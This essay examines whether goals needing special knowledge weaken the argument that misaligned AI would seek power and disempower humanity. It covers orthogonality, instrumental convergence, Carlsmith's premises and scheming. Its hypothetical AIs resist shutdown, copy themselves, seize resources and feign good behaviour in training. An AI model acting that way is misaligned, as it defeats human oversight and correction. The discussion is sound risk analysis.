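# Goals That Need Special Knowledge and the Argument for AI Catastrophe

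## The argument for catastrophe and the ideas it uses

The argument for catastrophe holds that a very capable AI with the wrong goal would seek power as a means to that goal, almost whatever the goal was, and could permanently disempower humanity. The argument assumes that an AI's ability is largely independent of its goal, so an AI that is good at achieving one goal would be about equally good at achieving any other. Some goals fit this assumption badly because pursuing them takes knowledge that a general understanding of the world does not supply. The argument might apply less strongly, or not at all, to an AI with such a goal.

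An old thought experiment involves such a goal. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI does not know how to prove it and more computing power would help, so it turns the matter of the solar system into computers, killing humanity in the process. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

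An AI can still be dangerous when it does not yet know how to achieve its goal. In the story, the AI takes the computers because it lacks the proof.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its library of mathematics certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finding it did not require dismantling a planet, as the AI does in the example. We learn little about the thought experiment itself from this, because helping a mathematician with a task is very different from wanting a proof above everything else. But it is a reason to be careful about guessing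 in advance which goals an AI can't achieve.

### Goals, world models and plans

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants as a means to another goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) and give it this goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Paperclips stand in for anything people would find close to worthless. Some writers now prefer the example of tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, so GreaterWrong's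 wiki entry is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*.

Saying that this AI "wants" paperclips means only that it chooses actions based on how many paperclips it expects them to produce, whether or not it has any feelings about them.

Almost everything the paperclip maximizer does will serve a subgoal. Paperclips are made from wire, wire is made from steel, and steel costs money, so the AI may open a bank account. It doesn't value the account for its own sake, and will close it if it finds a cheaper way to get steel. An agent's subgoals change in this way as it learns more, while its final goal stays the same.

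To choose among means, the agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, which it uses to predict what its actions would lead to. Planning is the search through possible courses of action for one whose predicted results rank high. Imagine an AI that runs a steel mill and has four plans open to it. Its world model covers furnaces, freight, the price of steel and so on, and yields these predictions (the numbers are invented):

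| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected footbridges |
|---|---|---|
| Make wire at the mill | 10 million | 0 |
| Make girders at the mill | 0 | 10 |
| Get a second mill, then make wire | 18 million | 0 |
| Get a second mill, then make girders | 0 | 18 |

A paperclip maximizer picks the plan with 18 million paperclips, and an AI whose goal is footbridges picks the plan with 18 footbridges. They can use the same table even though they value completely different things, because its entries are the same whichever column the reader cares about.

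In symbols, such a planner picks the plan π with the highest sum of P(o | π) × U(o) over all possible outcomes o. P(o | π) is the world model's probability that the plan leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the score the final goal assigns to that outcome. Replacing U with another function changes the ranking of plans but leaves every probability the same.

This is the main reason for believing in goal-independent competence, that is, ability that comes from a shared world model and from planning, and so serves any final goal about equally. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, makes the case with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People who took up the offer would have no special trouble with it. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. Both are questions of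 fact, and people can answer them without holding any view on whether paperclips are good. A paperclip maximizer asks the same two questions and simply doesn't need the money. (Yudkowsky also defends strong orthogonality, the further claim that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it.)

Yudkowsky argues that an AI obsessed with paperclips would study electromagnetism even if it had no curiosity, because doing so leads to more paperclips in the end. Someone might object that a mind without curiosity would make a poor scientist. He replies that whoever raises this objection has just noticed that studying electromagnetism helps make paperclips, and an AI that understands the world at least as well as the objector would notice it too.

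### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. If intelligence is plotted on one axis and final goals on the other, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent. For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

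Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than what many philosophers mean by rationality. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging his life so that the agony falls on Tuesdays, and the thesis is only about that kind of skill. The thesis could therefore be true even if there were moral facts that every fully rational being would obey, because an AI might be a superb planner without being fully rational in that sense.

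Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself may not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis is about what is possible, not how hard it would be in practice to give an AI a particular goal.

The thesis adds fairly little to the catastrophe argument. It removes the hope that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind, but it gives no reason to think that any actual AI will have a bad goal. The graph allows for kind agents too, and Yudkowsky concludes from it both that people could build a nice AI and that, if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice on its own.

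### Instrumental convergence

To show that an agent with an odd goal would be dangerous, the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful. A paperclip maximizer that did nothing but bend wire would be odd but harmless.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) was the first to work this out at length, in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in print in early 2008. He described "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. When he presented the paper at a conference that March, he used a chess-playing robot as his example, perhaps because it sounds harmless. In the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot resists shutdown, breaks into other machines to copy itself and steals resources, all for the sake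 of chess. More matter, energy and time would let it play more or better chess, whoever they belong to. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the point about shutdown to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then the robot should try to stay on.

Bostrom refined the idea. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that most people have good reason to file a tax return, since not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly anything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. In his version, certain things are worth getting because they raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents, though not necessarily all, will probably try to get them.

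In the table above, for example, the AI that wants paperclips and the AI that wants footbridges both start by getting a second mill. Someone who knew only that the AI was a good planner, and not what it was planning for, could have guessed this step. Getting a second mill is a generic subgoal, a means that helps with very many final goals. The generic subgoals that matter most for the catastrophe argument are gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

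### The argument in its short form

Informally, the argument starts with someone building an AI that can out-plan people and whose final goal turns out to be misaligned. A goal is aligned if people would find it acceptable for a very capable agent to pursue it, and misaligned otherwise. Orthogonality means the AI's intelligence will not correct the mistake. Instrumental convergence means the AI has reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal. People now own the resources and control the off switch. If the AI is capable enough, it takes both, and since it then has reason to keep them, people may never get a second try.

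Bostrom ends his paper with a version of this in which an AI's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The AI might cooperate with people for a long time because that is how it gets its computers. It would stop at once if it ever came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, so years of good behavior would not guarantee that the behavior would continue.

The informal version of the argument lumps together several premises, each of which could be false on its own. One easily missed premise is that the AI would be formidable at pursuing its particular goal, as well as formidable in general. People don't notice this premise in the paperclip example because everyone already knows how to make a paperclip.

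### Goals the world model does not cover

The AI at the steel mill could instead have the final goal of maximizing the number of living specimens of a deep-sea squid that nobody has managed to keep alive in a tank. It would then not know what to write in a squid column of the table. It knows a great deal about furnaces and freight, but not what the squid eats, how it breeds or what pressure it can stand. It couldn't work these things out by reasoning about steel, so it would have to investigate the squid.

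A goal's goal-specific knowledge cost is the extra data, experiment or computation it requires beyond what general competence supplies. The paperclip goal requires almost none. The squid goal could require a lot, and some goals may require more than any agent could ever obtain. The challenge to the catastrophe argument starts from these differences. If the world model does not serve every goal equally well, an AI could be brilliant in general and very bad at pursuing its own goal. Observers who infer from its general brilliance that it will be dangerously good at pursuing that goal may be overestimating it.

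A defender of the argument can accept the whole squid story and reply that the danger never came from what the AI knows about squid. Even if the AI knows nothing about keeping squid alive, it can see that ships, laboratories and money would help, and that it can't raise squid after someone has switched it off. Seeing this takes knowledge of ships, money and people, which a general world model already has. Ignorance might even make the AI more dangerous. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals, so an AI with a lot to learn about its goal, like the one in the Riemann story, has one more reason to want resources such as ships.

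An opposite worry is that the knowledge some goals require does make them harder for a capable AI to pursue, and that human welfare could be one of those goals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this in the discussion below Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier posting of Yudkowsky's article. He wrote that most of the plausible ways for orthogonality to fail are bad news, and that when he imagined it failing, "human values" seemed much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that is hard to pursue. He didn't think failure was the most likely case, but he thought Yudkowsky was far too confident that it wouldn't happen.

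Christiano suggested, as one mechanism, that an agent may not be able to run on large, all-purpose internal processes with a goal attached at the top, and that the goal may have to shape much of what happens further down. An agent with a complicated goal would then have at least slightly more work to do than an agent with a simple one, and what people value looks complicated. Bostrom made a related point about building the AI: he judged it "probably technically easier" to make a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. An AI that cared about people could therefore be at a disadvantage both in being given its goal, as Bostrom's remark implies, and in acting on it afterwards, as Christiano's mechanism implies.

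## What an agent must know to pursue a particular goal

How much an agent must learn to pursue a goal depends on what it already knows. An AI that had spent years running a public aquarium would have much less to learn about deep-sea squid than the AI at the steel mill, even if both had the same final goal. It also depends on the standard of success, because keeping ten squid alive takes less knowledge than breeding a million. A goal-specific knowledge requirement is therefore defined relative to a world model and a standard of success. It is the minimum extra data, experiment and computation that would let an agent with that world model predict the results of its plans, and score them, well enough to meet the standard. The definition uses the minimum because wasted effort, such as a year spent studying the wrong species, doesn't change how much the goal requires.

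A rough sum helps with sorting examples. It is a home-made simplification, not a formula from the literature, and its parts have no natural common unit:

*cost of competence at goal G = shared cost of the world model and planning + knowledge that only G needs + search for a plan that achieves G*

Planning here means the general ability to look for plans, and search means applying that ability to one goal. Computation can count as either knowledge or search, depending on whether the agent could already judge a finished plan. An agent lacks knowledge if it can't tell how well a plan it is given would do, and it has a search problem if it can tell but can't come up with a good plan by itself. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a search problem, because a computer could have checked a correct proof long before Alpöge and Claude found one in 2026.

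### Hard examples

Some goals fail because they are incoherent. No possible outcome would satisfy them, so neither knowledge nor search helps. The table sorts six goals, two of which (the apples and the hash of the universe) come from Yudkowsky's article on Arbital.

| Goal | Knowledge only this goal needs | Search for a plan | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Almost none | Easy | Good |
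| Living deep-sea squid | Diet, breeding, pressure | Probably manageable, given the biology | Good after research |
| A file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros | None | About 2^512 tries | Hopeless in practice |
| A zero hash for the quantum state of the universe | The exact state of everything | At least as hard | Hopeless |
| An apple count that is both even and odd | None | Nothing to find | Incoherent |
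| As many contented beings with feelings as possible | Which beings have feelings | Depends on the answer | Unclear |

Turning a whole planet into paperclips would take a lot of new engineering, but nearly all of it would also help turn a planet into footbridges. That engineering therefore counts as shared knowledge, so the need for it doesn't make the first row too generous.

SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any file into a string of 512 bits, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file scrambles the whole string. A laptop can quickly check whether a file's hash is all zeros, but nobody has published a way of finding such a file that does much better than trying one after another. The expected number of tries has 155 digits. The difficulty is almost entirely in the search. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent wants a zero hash for a digitized description of the universe's quantum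 state. That agent would also need knowledge nobody could obtain, because it would have to know the exact state of everything, including the computer it was using to work out the hash.

An agent that wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd may know everything about apples and be able to count them perfectly. It can easily work out that no number of apples would satisfy this goal.

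The goal about feelings is the hardest to place. The agent would have to know whether crabs, insects, or some of the programs it runs have feelings. It might predict every nerve impulse in a crab and still not know how to score a world full of contented crabs. Unlike with the squid, the agent's gap is in scoring outcomes rather than predicting them. If some experiment could settle which beings have feelings, the agent could learn what it needs, as with the squid, though perhaps only with enormous effort. If no observation could settle it, the goal is coherent, but no amount of resources would give the agent the knowledge it needs. It could also turn out that "feelings" doesn't refer to any one thing in nature. Then there would be nothing to discover, and someone would have to decide what the goal should mean.

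The agent could still act without knowing the answer. It could raise dogs, which are more likely to qualify than crabs. Its ignorance would be a handicap wherever the odds were poor, and the handicap might recur. In Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to keep checking that none of its own computations is sentient. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the checks add 5% to the computation it needs, and he expects a competent agent simply to do the extra computation.

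### The alien-payment test

The squid and the hash don't refute strong orthogonality, because Yudkowsky claims only that an agent is "as tractable as the goal". The weak form says that if people could work out how to make paperclips, then some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent doesn't have to be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, which means the sum has no fourth entry for the difficulty of wanting G.

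We can test strong orthogonality by comparing an agent that wants G for its own sake with an equally able agent that is paid well for G, as by the aliens who offer a million dollars per paperclip. If the paid agent could do better at achieving G, then wanting G itself makes an agent less capable, and strong orthogonality is false. For example, a mind might be able to stay devoted to paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and that blind spot, which a paid agent wouldn't need, might also make it a worse scientist.

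For Yudkowsky, the difficulty of a goal covers only the search for outward actions that bring about outward results. If an agent found it especially hard to keep paperclips as its goal, or to design a successor that shared the goal, that would count against the thesis, not as part of the goal's difficulty. Without this rule, the thesis would be true by definition and would predict nothing.

The squid goal easily passes the test. If aliens paid a marine biologist for each squid, the biologist would have to do the same research as an AI that valued squid. The hash and apple goals also pass, because no amount of money would help anyone achieve them.

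The goal about feelings needs more care, because payment can reveal information. If the aliens paid for a contented crab, the paid agent would learn something that an agent pursuing the goal for its own sake could not. Machine learning has a similar gap. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that an agent that can pursue any reward still has to act to discover what the reward is, if it learns about the reward only from something like a user's reactions. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that the aliens should pay in the far future, perhaps in another universe. She wants the belief about payment to work more like a final goal, but the change also stops the agent from learning from the payment, so it has to answer the same question about crabs as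 an agent pursuing the goal for its own sake.

People will work toward almost any goal if someone holds a gun to their head or pays them a salary. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong proposes an AI built on the same principle, with a simple component that rewards or punishes a clever component that does the work. The simple component doesn't have to be intelligent, but it must be able to detect whether its goal is being met. The design therefore works for goals involving paperclips, squid or anything else a device could measure, but not for goals involving contented beings with feelings, because nobody knows how to build a device that can measure those.

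Armstrong also restricts the thesis he defends. Like Bostrom, he excludes goals such as wanting to be stupid, and he also excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or five years to check each time. With these exceptions, he thinks, denying the thesis means claiming that for some goal, even a society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient agent that pursues it. The zero hash may be such a goal, but the difficulty has nothing to do with the agent wanting it.

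These examples are consistent with strong orthogonality, but they refute the claim that an AI would be equally good at pursuing any goal. The alien test compares two agents with the same goal and different reasons for pursuing it, whereas the claim about equal competence compares agents with different goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both goals require the same initial 1,000 units of effort, and that paperclips then take 5 more and squid 300 more. An agent that wants squid and an agent that aliens pay for squid both need 1,300 units, as strong orthogonality predicts. But 1,100 units would be enough for an excellent paperclip maker and only a poor squid keeper. If the AI's developers have already done the shared work, the gap looks even larger, because the squid keeper has sixty times as much left to do as the paperclip maker.

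One reply is that the work common to many goals will usually far exceed the work specific to any one of them. Yudkowsky describes a plan for making paperclips that has dozens of subgoals, from exploring space to laying the next stretch of rail for a cart of titanium. Most of the thinking goes into how to do things like build a space probe or a factory, and very little into what the factory is for. I think this is right about paperclips, where the last step is bending wire, but in the squid example the last step is the hard one.

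Taylor reads strong orthogonality as saying that the length of an agent's code is roughly the length needed for its intelligence plus the length needed for its goal. She doubts this because she thinks intelligence and goals interact. An agent states its goal in terms of what it believes exists, and a more intelligent agent revises those beliefs. "Paperclip" may be a natural category for a mind near the human level and an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, calls the result a compute penalty. The paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between physics and a rough human notion of bent wire, and it may lose to rivals that don't.

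But a worker whose pay depended on paperclips would have to do the same translation, so this penalty mostly belongs with the knowledge needed only for that goal. Taylor raises a more radical problem that the alien test doesn't resolve. As an agent gets smarter, its view of what the aliens would count as a paperclip also changes, so the test may not hold the goal fixed as intended. She admits that it is hard even to say how to measure this effect.

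### Why serving every goal is expensive

In the sum, an agent acquires the shared world model once and can then use it for anything. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that such a model requires so many resources that most agents will do without it.

He distinguishes design-time orthogonality, which means that people could build an AI for any goal, from runtime orthogonality, which means that a running AI could switch to any other goal. The AI at the steel mill has runtime orthogonality because its world model, planner and goal are separate parts.

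Many AI systems that learn by trial and error don't have separate parts for knowledge and goals. Planning anew at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a policy, which maps situations directly to actions. A policy trained for one goal may be terrible for another. At the extreme, developers train the whole system end to end on a single reward, as in the early work on deep Q-learning, where a neural network learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Such a system learns only about what affects that reward. If the mill's AI had learned this way, it might know exactly how hot steel should be for drawing wire but not how much weight a girder can bear, and its owner couldn't get that information from it later because it never learned it.

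This agent needs less of the knowledge that is shared across goals, but it has a lot to learn whenever its goal changes. Millidge thinks that this trade-off is often worthwhile, and that we shouldn't expect full orthogonality by default. Commenters on his post pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it is a claim about design time. Millidge agreed that he needed another word and suggested "well-factoredness". His argument also matters less for an agent that never changes its goal, such as a paperclip maximizer, because it doesn't need to prepare for other goals.

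*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) studies how much an agent must explore, in a simple setting, to prepare for whatever goal it is later given. The agent explores a world with a finite number of states, restarting after a fixed number of steps, without knowing what it will have to pursue. It is then given a reward and must produce a nearly optimal policy without exploring further. The paper presents an algorithm that can do this for arbitrarily many rewards after one round of exploration.

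Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved how much an agent must explore in the worst case to be ready for any reward. With S states, A actions, H steps and a permitted shortfall of ε, the number of rounds grows as S²AH³/ε². For an agent that knows its one reward in advance, it grows as SAH³/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent in a world with 1,000 states must explore about 1,000 times as much if it has to be ready for every reward. Roughly, an agent with one goal needs a single number for each action, how good its results are on average, while an agent that could receive any goal needs the probability of every state that might follow.

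If the agent knows in advance that the reward will come from a limited list, even a very long one, the extra factor of S disappears, at least when ε is small. Preparing for a great many goals therefore takes much less experience than preparing for every conceivable one. These results also assume that learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. Real steel beams resemble each other, so the factor of S would be a bad estimate for a real AI.

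### Concepts that don't fit

An agent's memory also limits which goals it can pursue. A roundworm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because it has no way to represent one. Taylor similarly says that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty the way mathematicians do.

A larger mind has room for more concepts, but it is still part of the world it is trying to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The larger computation always has more capacity than any agent inside it. The agent's model must therefore leave something out, and some possible goals will depend on what it leaves out.

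This doesn't tell us which concepts will be missing, and a model much smaller than the universe can include paperclips. An agent can also pursue something it can't describe, such as Christiano's example of an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. If a concept is too large for an agent to represent, an equally small agent working for aliens couldn't represent it either, so strong orthogonality still holds in this case.

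An agent might deliberately simplify its own goal. Bostrom notes that if part of a goal takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete that part.

### Broadly pretrained models

Millidge's end-to-end specialist does not describe today's large language models well. Developers first train these models to predict text on almost every subject, so a fact can be worth learning even if no single task depends on it. Users then set a goal by typing it in. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that such models have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which includes most goals a person might have. This resembles preparing for a long list of rewards, the easy case in Ridel and Cohen's mathematics, but only by analogy.

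There is also a theoretical reason to expect broadly capable agents to share a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many goals made up of several steps. They proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent would act under different goals can work out approximately how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

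√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal for this to work, because the proof uses only a small set of them. Agents that care only about the very next step are an exception and may have no world model at all.

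Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate world model could in principle find a good policy for any well-defined objective without more data. It would then need no additional knowledge for a particular goal. But their formula allows the agent to be ignorant about rare events. For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1 for an event that happens half the time, and at most about 0.02 for one that happens once in a hundred times. The second limit is larger than the event's actual probability, so the agent's behavior could be consistent with the event never happening. A goal that depended on that event could still require a lot of research.

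The theorem covers finite worlds with fixed rules in which the agent sees everything, and the experiments used a world of 20 states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds the agent sees only in part. Neither result shows that an agent plans with the model it contains. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that people use "world model" loosely, for anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a model only implicitly.

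Experiments with behavioral foundation models, which are agents that learn to act without a reward and can then be given one at test time, come closer to measuring how much more an agent must learn when its goal changes. A common design describes each situation by a fixed list of features and turns a new reward into a list of weights on those features. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments by Touati and colleagues in which such agents, controlling simulated bodies, did about 80% as well on new tasks as the best methods after full training on each task. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues found in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) that an agent could identify an unfamiliar reward and learn to pursue it within a few episodes.

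In these settings, then, an agent given a new goal loses some performance and needs a little data. Part of the loss comes from the limited list of features. If the features can't express a reward exactly, the agent pursues an approximation. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the usual way of choosing this approximation can be inaccurate about the most valuable situations. A longer list of features lets the agent represent more goals.

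The squid would be much harder than any of these tasks. In those tasks, the experimenters could state exactly what they were rewarding, and the agents had already practiced moving the bodies they would need. Nobody has written down how to keep this squid alive, so a language model couldn't have read it. Richens and colleagues expect agents to have to learn some things on the job wherever they can't model the world in advance. Agents can learn only as fast as they can interact with the world, so even an AI that remembered all of marine biology would have to wait for the squid to grow.

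## Which claim about goals the catastrophe argument needs

The short form of the catastrophe argument combined several premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separated six of them and assigned each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people. The labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which criticizes the argument.

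| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
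| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the overall estimate, about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

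Orthogonality isn't stated in any of the premises, but those from Alignment Difficulty onward rely on it. The first two premises are about systems that are good at work people want done. Alignment Difficulty assumes that a system could keep that ability while pursuing a different goal. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI to a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target rather than to a nuclear plant melting down. A missile's guidance works as well on the wrong target as on the right one, and the argument assumes that an AI's planning does too.

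Power-Seeking and Disempowerment rely on this more heavily, because the AI now has to overcome people who are trying to stop it. Thorstad argues that even a competent misaligned AI might not want power on that scale. Catastrophe relies on orthogonality for a different reason, which is that people might lose little by losing control to an AI wise enough to be kind. Carlsmith replies that if someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't persuade it that it ought to win.

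Nobody would deploy an AI whose goal made it bad at everything, so such a goal would be no threat. But an AI can be ignorant about its final goal and still be good at other things. Suppose the AI at the steel mill secretly wants living squid. It can make excellent steel without knowing what squid eat, and it has a reason to do so if good steel keeps it running.

### Some, most, likely and all

People who say that an AI can be competent whatever its goal might mean any of four things:

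- **Some:** an AI could be highly competent with at least one misaligned goal.
- **Most:** an AI could be highly competent with most possible goals.
- **Likely:** an AI would be highly competent with the goals that training is likely to produce.
- **All:** an AI could be highly competent with any goal whatever.

*All* is false, as the all-zero hash shows. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong gives another counterexample, an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Roughly, a reasoner's Gödel statement is a truth that that reasoner can't prove, so the agent would guarantee its failure by becoming that version.

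One counterexample refutes *All*, but not *Some* or *Most*. It would count against *Likely* only if training had a real chance of producing that goal, and nobody expects training to produce an AI with the goal of a zero hash for the universe.

*Some* is very hard to deny, but it shows only that a catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

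Bostrom's graph of possible agents doesn't show how often anyone will build each of them. The word "orthogonal" makes this easy to miss, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated", and a reader who takes it that way may conclude that an AI's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. If acceptable goals are also a tiny part of all possible goals, the reader may then infer that a superintelligence will almost certainly have an unacceptable one. But the only practical way to build a superintelligence might be to copy human brains, in which case it would probably start out with human motives. Or acceptable goals might be about as easy to instill as any others, and nearly every developer would choose them. A correlation could also make unacceptable goals more likely, as it would if Bostrom is right that an AI that only wants digits of pi is easier to build than one that cares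 about people.

A claim about *most* goals isn't enough either, because it is only about how many possible goals there are of each kind. If training always produced goals from a small subset, only that subset would matter. An AI could be very bad at achieving 99% of possible goals, and the catastrophe argument would be unaffected if the remaining 1% included the goals AIs actually end up with.

The argument therefore needs something like *Likely*. More exactly, it needs the following sum to be reasonably large:

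*the sum, over all dangerous goals G, of P(G) × C(G)*

P(G) is the probability that training produces G, and C(G) is the probability that an AI with that goal would be competent enough to threaten people. *Likely* is slightly stronger than necessary, because the sum can be large even if a few likely goals make an AI harmless. An exotic counterexample has a P(G) of almost zero, so it barely changes the sum and is no reason to change the numbers in the table of premises. But suppose a reader became convinced that half of the AIs that would otherwise disempower humanity would know too little to do it. That reader could cut Disempowerment from 40% to 20%, which would lower the total from 5% to about 2.6%.

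Armstrong makes a related distinction between Incompleteness and Convergence. Incompleteness means that there are some goals no superintelligence designed by people could have. Convergence means that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. Strange examples can at most support something like Incompleteness. To be reassured, we would need something closer to Convergence, and the small set would have to consist of goals people could live with. Armstrong finds Convergence very unlikely, partly because designers with other goals in mind would do everything they could to prevent it.

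### A hundred goals

Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 goals, of which 90 are dangerous and 10 are benign. A goal is dangerous if a competent AI with that goal would seek power over people, and benign otherwise. Some misaligned goals are benign in this sense. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI running an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it is supposed to serve, but doesn't try to gain or keep control of anything.

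Suppose that some goals require so much special knowledge that an AI with one of them is useless. Its developers scrap it and train others until one works.

| Goals that are too costly | Dangerous goals left | Benign goals left | Chance that the working AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Half of each kind | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 45 dangerous goals | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 9 benign goals | 90 | 1 | 99% |

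In the second row, half of all goals are counterexamples to *All*, far more than anyone has proposed, yet the danger is unchanged. The last row has only nine counterexamples, but they increase the danger. The effect depends on whether the goals that need a lot of special knowledge tend to be dangerous or benign.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

*new odds of danger = old odds × (fraction of dangerous goals left ÷ fraction of benign goals left)*

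The original odds that a goal is dangerous are 9 to 1. Ruling out half of the dangerous goals and none of the benign ones lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of danger. To bring the odds to even, the need for special knowledge would have to rule out 80 of the 90 dangerous goals and none of the benign ones. Even if it ruled out 89, the chance of danger would still be 1 in 11.

The example depends on the developers trying again. If they gave up after one failure, ruling out half of each kind would cut the chance of ending up with a dangerous AI from 90% to 45%, since half of all attempts would fail. Companies that have spent billions of dollars on a technology are unlikely to give up after one failure, although each failure would delay them, and other people could use the delay to work on safety.

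In practice, the need for special knowledge also handicaps an AI to varying degrees. The squid goal might make an AI slow to achieve its goal without making it useless. The rule still works if it gives each goal less weight the more that goal handicaps an AI, instead of either including or excluding it entirely.

We can't tell from the examples so far which row is closest to the truth. Maximizing paperclips needs little special knowledge and is dangerous, while maximizing squid needs a lot and is probably also dangerous. Maximizing the number of contented beings may need the most, and it most resembles something people would want. That would fit Christiano's suspicion that human values are harder to pursue than paperclips, and it points toward the last row, but nobody should infer a correlation from three goals that writers picked because they were vivid.

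### Counting goals is not assigning probabilities

The example assumed that all 100 goals were equally likely. Some arguments about real AI systems rely on a similar assumption. The fullest debate about whether it is justified concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to get power later.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a counting argument for scheming. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training. A schemer can earn the same reward while wanting paperclips, staples or happiness in the long run, because good behavior is only a means to whatever it wants. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith says the basic case for expecting misalignment is similar, since it treats alignment as a very narrow target among possible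 goals.

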